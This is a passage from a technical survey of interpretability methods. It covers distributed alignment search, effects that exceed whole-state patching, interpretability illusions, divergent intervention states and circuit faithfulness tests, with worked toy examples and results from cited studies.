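Swapping part of the state therefore changes the output more than swapping all of it exactly when swapping the rest moves the output back. Suppose the state has two coordinates, both of which rise by 1 from base to source, and the output is three times the first coordinate minus twice the second. Copying only the first coordinate from the source raises the output by 3, copying only the second lowers it by 2, and copying both raises it by 1. Copying only the first has a larger effect than copying both only because it leaves the second at its base value.

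Swapping along one direction can change the output more than swapping the whole state, even if the runs differ in only one coordinate. Suppose the first coordinate rises by 1, the second stays the same, and the output is their sum. Copying the whole state adds 1 to the output. A swap along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first coordinate moves the state by (0.85, 0.35) and adds 1.21. The extra effect comes from moving the second coordinate by 0.35, although it has the same value in both runs. Adding the rest of the change, (0.15, −0.35), would undo that move and lower the output by 0.21.

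How large the excess can get depends on the angle $\theta$ between the average change in the state and the direction the output reads. If all pairs share the same output direction, the largest effect of any single direction is

$$\frac{\text{largest effect}}{\text{whole-state effect}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

and the direction halfway between the two reaches it. The ratio is 1.21 at 45 degrees and 1.5 at 60 degrees. In the last state before the output, on tasks that always contrast the same two answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

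### Complete and partial cuts

Whole-state patching is a natural baseline because it transfers everything the network computed at a site and requires no training. Its effect equals the total effect at some sites, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call complete cuts. One kind of complete cut is every position of one layer, as in their earlier result for inputs of equal length. The other is the readout, the last layer's output at the last position, from which the network computes the answer.

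A single position in a middle layer is only a partial cut, so researchers have to measure its effect, which may be larger than the total effect. In Pythia-410M, copying the states at two sentiment words produced about 120% of the total effect in two of the layers, even though no subspace was learned. An effect above 100% at a partial cut therefore doesn't prove that training the subspace inflated it. The right comparison is with the effect of copying the whole state at the same site.

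### The training objective sets the size of the effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory at the readout in fourteen models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks from six published sources. They measured effects as changes in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. For each model and task, they trained DAS on a single direction with several losses, using the same random starting directions for each loss.

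Cross-entropy falls as the probability of the source's answer rises, so a larger effect keeps lowering the loss until that probability gets close to 1. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. A squared error aimed at the total effect is lowest when the learned effect equals it, and DAS trained with this loss ended up a median of 3.0% away from the total effect. The network, data and starting points were the same, so the difference comes from the loss.

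The exceptions also fit this account. In most of the sentences where cross-entropy training could have exceeded the total effect but didn't, the base's answer was "ever", a word to which the models already gave a very low probability. Making an unlikely word even less likely barely improves cross-entropy, so training stopped short of the largest possible effect.

A real feature that works against the variable could also explain an excess. Some CausalGym pairs change the noun as well as its number, as in "senators" and "minister", and the change of noun might weaken the whole-state effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the median DAS effect was 1.20 to 2.14 times the total effect, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. So the change of noun didn't cause the excess, though these pairs can't separate number from other properties of plural forms.

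The excess also persists on new examples. On facts about cities and other entities, cross-entropy DAS exceeded the total effect on test prompts in 223 of the 224 cases where a single direction could do so. A held-out test reveals when a direction works only for the training examples, but not when its effect is too large on every example.

### Learned directions that redirect attention

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites inside six small models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with a swap of one other region of the same layer. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

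Using the total effect as the target for the squared error no longer prevents the excess here, because a single site normally produces only part of that effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used the site's own whole-state effect as the target instead, the learned effects came close to it.

Much of the excess depends on attention. Freezing all the attention patterns downstream of the site removed 58% of the summed excess, but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. A learned swap can make a later head attend to a position it otherwise ignores. Suppose the head's score for a position depends only on the second coordinate of the state there, and the two runs differ by 12 in the first coordinate alone. Copying the whole state leaves the score unchanged. A swap along the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes changes each coordinate by 6, so the score rises by 6. If the position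 received 1% of the head's attention before the swap, it now receives 80%.

In the earlier movie-review example with Qwen2.5-0.5B, this seems to happen at the verb, "cherished". In layer 10, DAS on the verb's state produced 0.86 of the total effect, compared with 0.09 for copying the whole state. With attention frozen, the DAS effect fell to the same 0.09. At the readout, there is no later attention to redirect, so freezing changes nothing and the excess comes from the geometry alone.

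### CausalGym and a published sentiment direction

CausalGym ranks methods by how strongly their swaps change the output, which favours DAS because it is trained to produce large changes. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CausalGym's released code passes the base and source token positions in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 published scores, while the other methods beat whole-state patching in only 76 of 600.

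After the code was corrected, two kinds of methods that don't optimize the swap's effect rose to about the level of whole-state patching on the 19 tasks. One uses the difference between the average states of two classes, and the other uses the direction of a linear probe. DAS remained well above both. On the researchers' own maps of the benchmark, almost all of the gap between DAS and whole-state patching came from effects that whole-state patching did not produce at the same sites. DAS's lead is therefore weak evidence that it locates variables better.

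CausalGym had inferred a path that information takes through Pythia-1B in sentences where words such as "ever" depend on an earlier "no", and whole-state patching supported it. A sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4B had been reported at 109.8% of the total effect. A new run gave 114.7%, but the uncertainty interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so swapping the direction may not have a larger effect than swapping the whole state.

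Accuracy can hide the fact that a swap's effect exceeds the total effect. Two swaps that produce the source's answer on every pair both score 100%, even if one moves the log odds three times as far. In 317 of the 1,103 readout cases where cross-entropy DAS exceeded the total effect, both DAS and whole-state patching got every test pair right.

### A check to report with learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps whenever researchers report a learned effect:

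1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site, both alone and together with one other region of the layer, and keep whichever shows the larger contribution from the site.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of it, with an uncertainty interval. Attribute any excess to the direction that the training objective chose, and don't treat it as extra evidence about the site.
3. If the whole state has no positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

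They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention frozen. The next table shows the results of this check on the movie review, with each effect given as a fraction of the total effect.

| Site | DAS | Whole state | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
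| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

"Sweet" is the only site where the learned effect stays within what the network itself produces. At "I", a map of DAS effects would suggest that the network uses the site, but the whole-state result doesn't support this.

The check measures the size of an effect, so a direction that passes could still represent the wrong variable. It also works best when the intended output is the source's answer. In the hierarchical equality task, the correct result of a swap can be an answer that neither run gives, but copying the whole hidden layer always produces the source's answer. In those cases, swapping a learned subspace should match the high-level model more often than swapping the whole state, and this isn't a sign of inflation.

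### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the state, but the theory of causal abstraction also allows maps that bend and stretch it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the map, every interchange intervention can succeed for almost any pairing of network and algorithm. The theorem has five assumptions:

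- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- Every possible output can be reached from some state at every layer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, these assumptions are enough because the map can carry out the algorithm itself. Each input has its own state, so a flexible map can write a complete label of the input into the coordinates to be swapped and another into the rest. After a swap, one label identifies the source and the other identifies the base. The inverse map can then send this pair of labels to a state that produces whatever output the algorithm predicts. The network only has to turn that state into an output.

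To find out whether training can discover such maps, Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with an invertible neural network. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the model held the variables. The invertible network achieved nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so its results no longer suggested a location. It also scored more than 80% on a model with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

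The same problem appeared in Pythia language models on the IOI task, where the algorithm's one variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The flexible map scored almost 100% even in models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, which only begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Scores for rotations followed the model's own accuracy much more closely, though they sometimes exceeded it.

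These maps worked on new examples, but IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that it will generalize, so testing with new names or new kinds of sentences can rule out some of the false alignments that the theorem allows.

### Restricting the map

One response is to specify the permitted maps as part of the claim. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines what it means to implement an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps. Its example is a circuit for the equality task that stores the final answer and whether the first pair matches, but never whether the second pair matches. A nonlinear map can recover the missing value by checking whether the two stored values are equal. With that map, the circuit counts as implementing the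 usual algorithm, although interventions on the missing variable become complicated rewrites of the circuit.

Restricting the maps to linear ones would exclude this case, but the restriction needs to be justified. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that researchers have found many variables with linear maps and that, when they wrote, no one had found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. They also cite a small recurrent network that stores sequences nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for nonlinear representations is stronger, and conclude that researchers have no principled way to balance a map's flexibility against its accuracy.

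*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later showed that linear maps can also be too flexible, because they can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that steers the output. For example, an unused neuron might be −1 for sentences about a man and +1 for sentences about a woman, while another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping along the direction halfway between the two turns a difference in gender into a push toward a plural verb. The network then appears to use the subject's gender to select "is" or "are", although it never does so in ordinary use.

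They produced this effect in Pythia-1B with a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates. All the subjects were singular, so copying the whole state from a sentence about a woman should not make the verb plural. Comparing the learned swap with whole-state patching would therefore expose the problem. A held-out test alone would not have exposed it, because the learned swap also worked on held-out sentences.

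A second case involved a more plausible variable, the carry in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 into the tens column. Swapping in the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers could not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B using rotations, but with the slightly more flexible map they found a two-dimensional subspace where the swap worked. Removing the subspace only lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, though other parts of the model might have compensated. More tellingly, the researchers could use the same distinction between carrying and not carrying to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which should not be possible with a real carry variable.

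These cases separate two claims that high IIA can seem to support together: that a network agrees with a high-level model under matching interventions, and that each variable has been located in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under every matching intervention doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Locating a variable also requires matching particular parts of the network to particular variables.

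### Matching variables to sites by their effects

DAS also requires a separate search at each candidate site, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. *PLOT* compares the effects of swaps first and learns a rotation only later, if at all. It swaps each high-level variable and each candidate site on the same pairs of inputs and records how the output changes. Suppose swapping a variable should change the output on the first and third of four pairs, giving the record (1, 0, 1, 0). A site with the record (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0) matches the variable much better than one with (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9).

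The method matches all variables and sites together using optimal transport, which moves weight from one collection to another in the way that minimizes the total squared distance between matched records, with each distance multiplied by the weight moved. This gives each variable a set of weights over the sites. *PLOT* then uses separate calibration pairs to choose how many sites to swap and how strongly. It can also start with whole layers, pick the best one, and then either search for smaller parts within it or pass it to DAS.

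On the hierarchical equality task, *PLOT* reached 99.3% IIA in about 4 seconds, while DAS reached 99.7% in 184 seconds. A harder test used multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-2B, with one variable for the position of the correct answer and another for its letter.

| Method | Position IIA | Letter IIA | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLOT* in two stages, without DAS | 76.4% | 95.8% | 68 |
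| *PLOT* followed by DAS | 88.1% | 86.9% | 25 |
| DAS at every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 510 |

Using *PLOT* to choose the layer made DAS about 20 times faster but lowered average accuracy by about two percentage points. Without DAS, *PLOT* did better on the letter but much worse on the position, so a rotation seems to help more with the position than with the letter.

Researchers using *PLOT* still need to check the size of an effect, because its calibration step picks the number of sites and the strength that give the highest IIA, and that strength can push a site past its source value. If two sites have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the strength is 2, the first moves 1.4 times as far as in an ordinary swap and the second 0.6 times as far.

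## Interventions that create internal states the network never reaches

A subspace swap combines two parts of a state that each come from a real input, but the network may never produce those parts together. Swapping whole components can also create states the network never reaches. In the toy network from the first section, $a$ and $b$ both copy the input, so they are equal for every input. Swapping $a$ alone changes it to 5 while $b$ stays at 2.

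Suppose the network also has a component that adds 10 to the output whenever $a$ and $b$ differ, which never happens on real inputs. Swapping $a$ while holding $b$ fixed activates this component, so the output rises from 6 to 25 instead of 15. A researcher would credit the extra 10 to $a$, although it appears only because $b$ stayed fixed. The component is a hidden pathway, a route that is inactive on real inputs but becomes active under an intervention.

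### One direction made from two

A swap along a single direction changes the output only if the two runs differ along that direction and the output depends on it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can have these two properties for unrelated reasons. In their example, a network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$.

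$h_1$ varies with the input but does not affect the output, so its direction is disconnected. $h_2$ affects the output but is 0 on every input, so its direction is dormant. Only $h_3$ carries information from the input to the output. The next table uses 1 as the base and 5 as the source.

| Swap | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
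| $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along the sum of the $h_1$ and $h_2$ directions | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_3$ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and have the same $h_2$. Projecting this difference onto the direction halfway between the two axes gives a change of 2 in each coordinate. Because $h_2$ has a weight of 2 in the output, the output rises by 4 and matches that of the source run, even though $h_3$ keeps its value from the base run.

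In general, let $d$ be a disconnected direction and $e$ a dormant one, both of length 1 and at right angles. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the runs, a swap along $d + e$ moves the state by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(d \cdot \Delta)(d + e).$$

The size of the move comes entirely from $d$, and its effect on the output comes entirely from $e$.

We can think of $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the neurons of an MLP and $h_3$ as the skip connection around it. Copying all of the MLP's activations from the source then has no effect, but copying them along only one direction appears to transfer the answer.

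### The cases in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They studied the signal about the repeated name's position that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output.

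The researchers used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much of the logit difference each swap removed. If a swap removes more than 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
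| The part of it that the MLP's output can carry | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the name movers' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation doesn't change the output as intended. The residual stream direction passes both comparisons, although its effect is somewhat larger than that of the whole state, as often happens with DAS. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular names doesn't explain the MLP result. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search can succeed without using anything the MLP has learned.

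The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping one MLP direction between prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum could change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated this effect, and swapping the whole MLP had little effect.

This result is also relevant to ROME, a method that edits a fact by slightly changing an MLP's weights. Earlier research found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 is close to an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention almost completely fails without its disconnected part. The edit may therefore create a new path to the output instead of changing a stored fact.

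Any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream probably contains directions with both a disconnected part and a dormant part. The MLP's neurons usually reflect the signal as it passes, which supplies the disconnected part. Some combination of neurons can also write the signal back to the stream, which supplies the dormant part.

### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label and consider the effect normal for distributed representations. They argue that natural states usually vary along some directions that the next layer ignores, so even a correct direction can have a disconnected part.

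They support this with the three-value network. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and the part of $h_3$ along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction everyone accepts appears to fail the test, but only because the vector is short. Rescaling it to length 1 gives exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues write that this would increase the shortfall. The connected part of the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because it points the same way. The test can't distinguish any two directions in a network whose output depends on only one, so the example is weak evidence about an MLP whose output depends on 768.

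A stronger objection is that the same network has two valid descriptions. If we rotate $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 45 degrees, one new coordinate contributes $x$ to the output and the other contributes $-x$. In these coordinates, the network computes $x - x + x$, and the swap changes one of two real contributions that normally cancel. Wu and colleagues accept that a network can have several correct abstractions.

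Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is possible but think it is unlikely for real MLPs, because it would require strong signals to cancel almost exactly in many layers, and because the directions appear even when the weights are random. They also treat heads and MLPs as meaningful units. In the three-value network, any rotation of the hidden values is as good as another, but in a transformer, making the illusory direction look like the main route would require mixing an MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

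The two sides also disagree about the IOI result. Because only 4.2% of answers flipped, Wu and colleagues consider it a failure to find any structure. They point out that lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half the logit difference without changing the answer. But GPT-2's usual preference is much stronger than in that example. Removing 46.7% of an average difference of 3.5 lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a real change even if the answer stays the same.

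Their criticism of the factual experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it only had to make the network return one particular answer. Many directions could do that, and they may not work for other facts.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. The two sides therefore agree on where the network carries the position of the names. They disagree on whether an effect that appears only under intervention reveals structure in the network or misleads researchers about it. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Whatever the effect is called, the state (3, 2, 1) is poor evidence for a claim about how the network computes its answers on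 real inputs, because no input produces that state.

### Divergent states

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies how often interventions produce divergent states. It defines divergence relative to what a swap is meant to produce. If the swap should give a state of class $K$, the result is divergent when it lies outside the set of states that natural inputs of class $K$ produce, even if it is normal for another class.

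Combining coordinates from two runs almost always produces some states the network never reaches naturally. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that every such swap stays inside the natural set only if the set contains every combination of its coordinates' values. A convex set, which has no holes or dents, meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

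They also measured divergence in language models for three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and using an extended version of DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the resulting states were farther from the natural states than a comparison sample of natural states was. They tested each method in only one main setting, so the results show that divergence occurs with common methods but not how often it affects published findings.

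### Harmless and harmful divergence

A divergent state can be harmless. Swapping $h_3$ in the three-value network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but the mismatch is in $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output. Grant and colleagues call a change behaviourally null if adding it to any state in a chosen set doesn't change the result of the later computation. Such a change doesn't undermine a claim about that result, but it could still mislead someone studying the steps inside the computation.

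One example of harmful divergence is a small classifier with four inputs, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and three units. It answers A if the units' activities add up to more than 0. The third unit is active only if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds $h_3 + h_4$, which never happens on natural inputs. To change the answer from B to A, a researcher adds the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the inputs.

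| State | Inputs to the units | Activities of the units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

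The network now classifies both cases of B as A, so the intervention looks completely successful. But it classifies case 1 as A only through the third unit, which it never uses for natural examples of A.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the changed state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. Here, that gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) in both cases, and the total falls to 0. This removes the hidden pathway, but it also removes the effect in case 2, which came through a unit that natural A states use. An average of two natural states need not be natural, and this average of the two A states doesn't count as A.

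Divergence can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, whose score depends on the third unit and on a context value. When the context value is 0.5, the network still classifies the changed case 1 as A. At 0.9, it classifies the case as C, although no natural state would be classified as C at that value. A test run only at 0.5 would miss the problem.

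### Training swaps to stay near natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS objective called the counterfactual-latent loss. Suppose a swap should produce a state in which one variable has the value $u$ and another has the value $w$. They collect natural states with those values and average them to get a target, $h_{CL}$. The loss for the swapped state $\hat h$ is

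$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}),$$

so it falls as the swapped state gets closer to the target and points in a more similar direction. A weight controls how much it counts relative to matching the high-level model's output.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small weights reduced divergence without lowering IIA. Grant and colleagues also tested a version that applies only to the directions aligned with the variables, on a synthetic task with ten classes. It reduced the earth mover's distance to 0.007, from 0.032 with ordinary DAS training, while IIA stayed above 99%. Its alignments also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

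The loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence. A hidden pathway that switches on just outside the natural range could remain, and the averaged target could itself be unnatural, as in the classifier above.

### A benchmark with known hidden pathways

To test a detector of harmful divergence, researchers need to know which swaps worked through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen created known cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. The models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after ones such as "The king from Paris said that".

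Each pathway unit reads one direction $u$ of the input $x$ to a later MLP and computes

$$\max(0,\; u \cdot x - b).$$

The threshold $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes the later state past the threshold activates it. Liu and Chen built four kinds of pathway:

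- new units that write directly toward an answer;
- units that drive one existing neuron;
- units that spread their drive over 64 existing neurons;
- units that spread it over 128 neurons and keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual.

They ran about 1.4 million interventions and repeated the calculation with the pathways switched off. A swap that produced the intended answer only with the pathways on had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

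### Why distance from natural states misses them

Some detectors measure only how far the swapped state is from natural states. One uses the distance to the nearest natural state, and another uses the distance to a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states. A test proposed by Grant and colleagues takes the part of the swapped state that lies off this surface, adds it to other natural states and checks whether the network's outputs change.

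Liu and Chen instead examine the layers after the swap. Their detector reruns the swap but limits every later MLP neuron to the range it takes in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the logit difference disappears. A second version first moves each layer's activations onto a surface fitted to similar natural activations, which might catch unusual combinations of activations.

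The next table gives the range of average scores across models and tasks, for successful swaps only. A score of 1 means the detector ranks every wrong-mechanism success above every genuine one, and 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | First three kinds of pathway | Pathways within natural ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance to the fitted surface | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
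| Test by Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Limiting later neurons to natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activations to the fitted surface, then limiting them | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Scores below 0.5 mean that wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift in the internal state can activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal pathway often takes a larger shift. Discarding the states furthest from natural ones could therefore remove genuine successes while keeping wrong-mechanism ones.

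The high scores in the first column result partly from how success is defined. A new unit that is always silent has a natural range of exactly zero, so limiting it to that range switches it off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen define a wrong-mechanism success. The second column is a harder test, where the surface-based version scored 0.73 to 0.85 on the Pythia models, but only 0.57 on the pronoun task in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. Small differences between scores mean little, because rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed some of them by up to 0.21.

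### Training that finds hidden pathways

DAS often found the planted pathways without being directed to them. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with any of the first three kinds of pathway present, the pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81% to 100% of its successes. For "is" and "are", the share of such successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. High IIA is therefore weak evidence about the natural mechanism, because training can select whichever route changes the output most easily.

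In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for downstream activations that lie far from natural ones. On the pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successful swaps that depended mainly on the pathways from almost 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed when they also barred DAS from using the directions that carry most of the natural variation. Fewer swaps then succeeded, and at least 92% of those that did still depended mainly on the pathways.

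The downstream detector was also run on the original models, which have no planted pathways. For ordinary swaps, mean differences and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes lost more than a typical natural logit difference when later neurons had to stay in range. But in Qwen, when DAS could not use the main direction of variation or the direction it had learned before, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" and "are" task lost more than that. These may be natural examples of hidden pathways, but there is no known answer to compare them with, and the limits may have affected later layers.

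The low rates are only partly reassuring. In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its natural range. The detector also checks only MLP neurons at the last position, so it can miss pathways through attention or at other positions.

### Checks before trusting a swap

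Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because every update to a position passes through it and a separate hidden route is less likely. Researchers can then compare the swap with several controls.

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole component | A direction has an effect but the whole component doesn't | Real contributions inside a component may cancel |
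| Remove the part of the direction that later layers can't read | Most of the effect disappears | The unreadable part is hard to define when many components read the state |
| Give the component random weights and repeat the search | The search still succeeds | The original direction could still be right |
| Limit later neurons to their natural ranges | The answer loses much of its margin | Unusual combinations of normal values |
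| Repeat the swap in other contexts | The output changes in ways the explanation doesn't predict | Contexts that nobody tests |

How much these checks matter depends on the claim. A researcher who only wants to show that changing a direction can control the output may accept a hidden pathway, because the intervention still controls the output. But the same result can't support a claim that the network uses that direction when no one intervenes.

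## Testing a circuit by replacing everything outside it

A circuit is a claim that a set of components is enough to produce a behaviour. To test it, researchers usually run the network on clean prompts, replace the output of every component outside the circuit, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This measurement is the circuit's faithfulness score. The test involves the same choices as swapping a single component, but they now apply to most of the network.

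### The score and the direction of the test

On tasks with a right and a wrong answer, a common score is the percentage of the logit difference that the circuit recovers:

$$100 \times \frac{d_{\text{circuit}}}{d_{\text{full}}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{full}}$ is the full network's logit difference, and $d_{\text{circuit}}$ is the logit difference after replacing the values of everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit scored 87%, meaning that keeping only its 26 heads lowered the average logit difference from 3.56 to about 3.1.

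At 100%, the circuit has the same logit difference between the right and wrong answers as the full network. Above 100%, its logit difference is larger than the network's, and below 0% it gives the wrong answer the higher logit. A circuit that scores 150% is therefore no closer to the network's behaviour than one that scores 50%.

Researchers can also run the network on a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's components to their clean values. The toy network from the first section shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. Components $a$ and $b$ copy the input, $c$ is $a \times b$, and the output is $a + c$. The clean input 5 gives an output of 30, and the corrupted input 2 gives 6. Suppose someone proposes that $c$ alone is the circuit.

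| Test | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Output | Share of the drop from 30 to 6 avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore $c$ in the corrupted run | 2 | 2 | 25 | 27 | 88% |
| Corrupt $a$ and $b$ in the clean run | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0% |

The restored value of $c$ comes from a full clean run, so it already includes the contributions of $a$ and $b$. In the second test, $c$ has to compute its value from what $a$ and $b$ pass on, and it fails. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that restoring a circuit lets clean information reach it through connections outside the circuit, while corrupting everything else forces clean information to travel through the circuit. Only the second test supports the claim that the circuit is enough by itself.

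Altogether there are four versions of the test, with different expected results.

| Run | What the researcher replaces | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted values | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean values | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Everything else, with corrupted values | The behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | Everything else, with clean values | The behaviour stays absent |

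### Six choices

Miller and colleagues describe a circuit test in terms of six choices. They surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, or learned features |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges or whole paths |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another input |
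| Token positions | All positions, or only those outside the circuit |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

The size of a circuit's smallest unit limits what the circuit can describe. If that unit is a whole attention head, for example, the circuit can't separate two signals that one head carries.

Replacing whole paths requires the treeified network, which is often too expensive, so Miller and colleagues tested only nodes and edges.

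They recommend testing edges if the circuit is a set of edges, and testing particular token positions if the circuit specifies them. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections between heads at certain positions. Their faithfulness test accounted for positions, but it replaced whole heads, so it left every connection between two circuit heads intact, including those the circuit omits.

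### What the choices do to the IOI score

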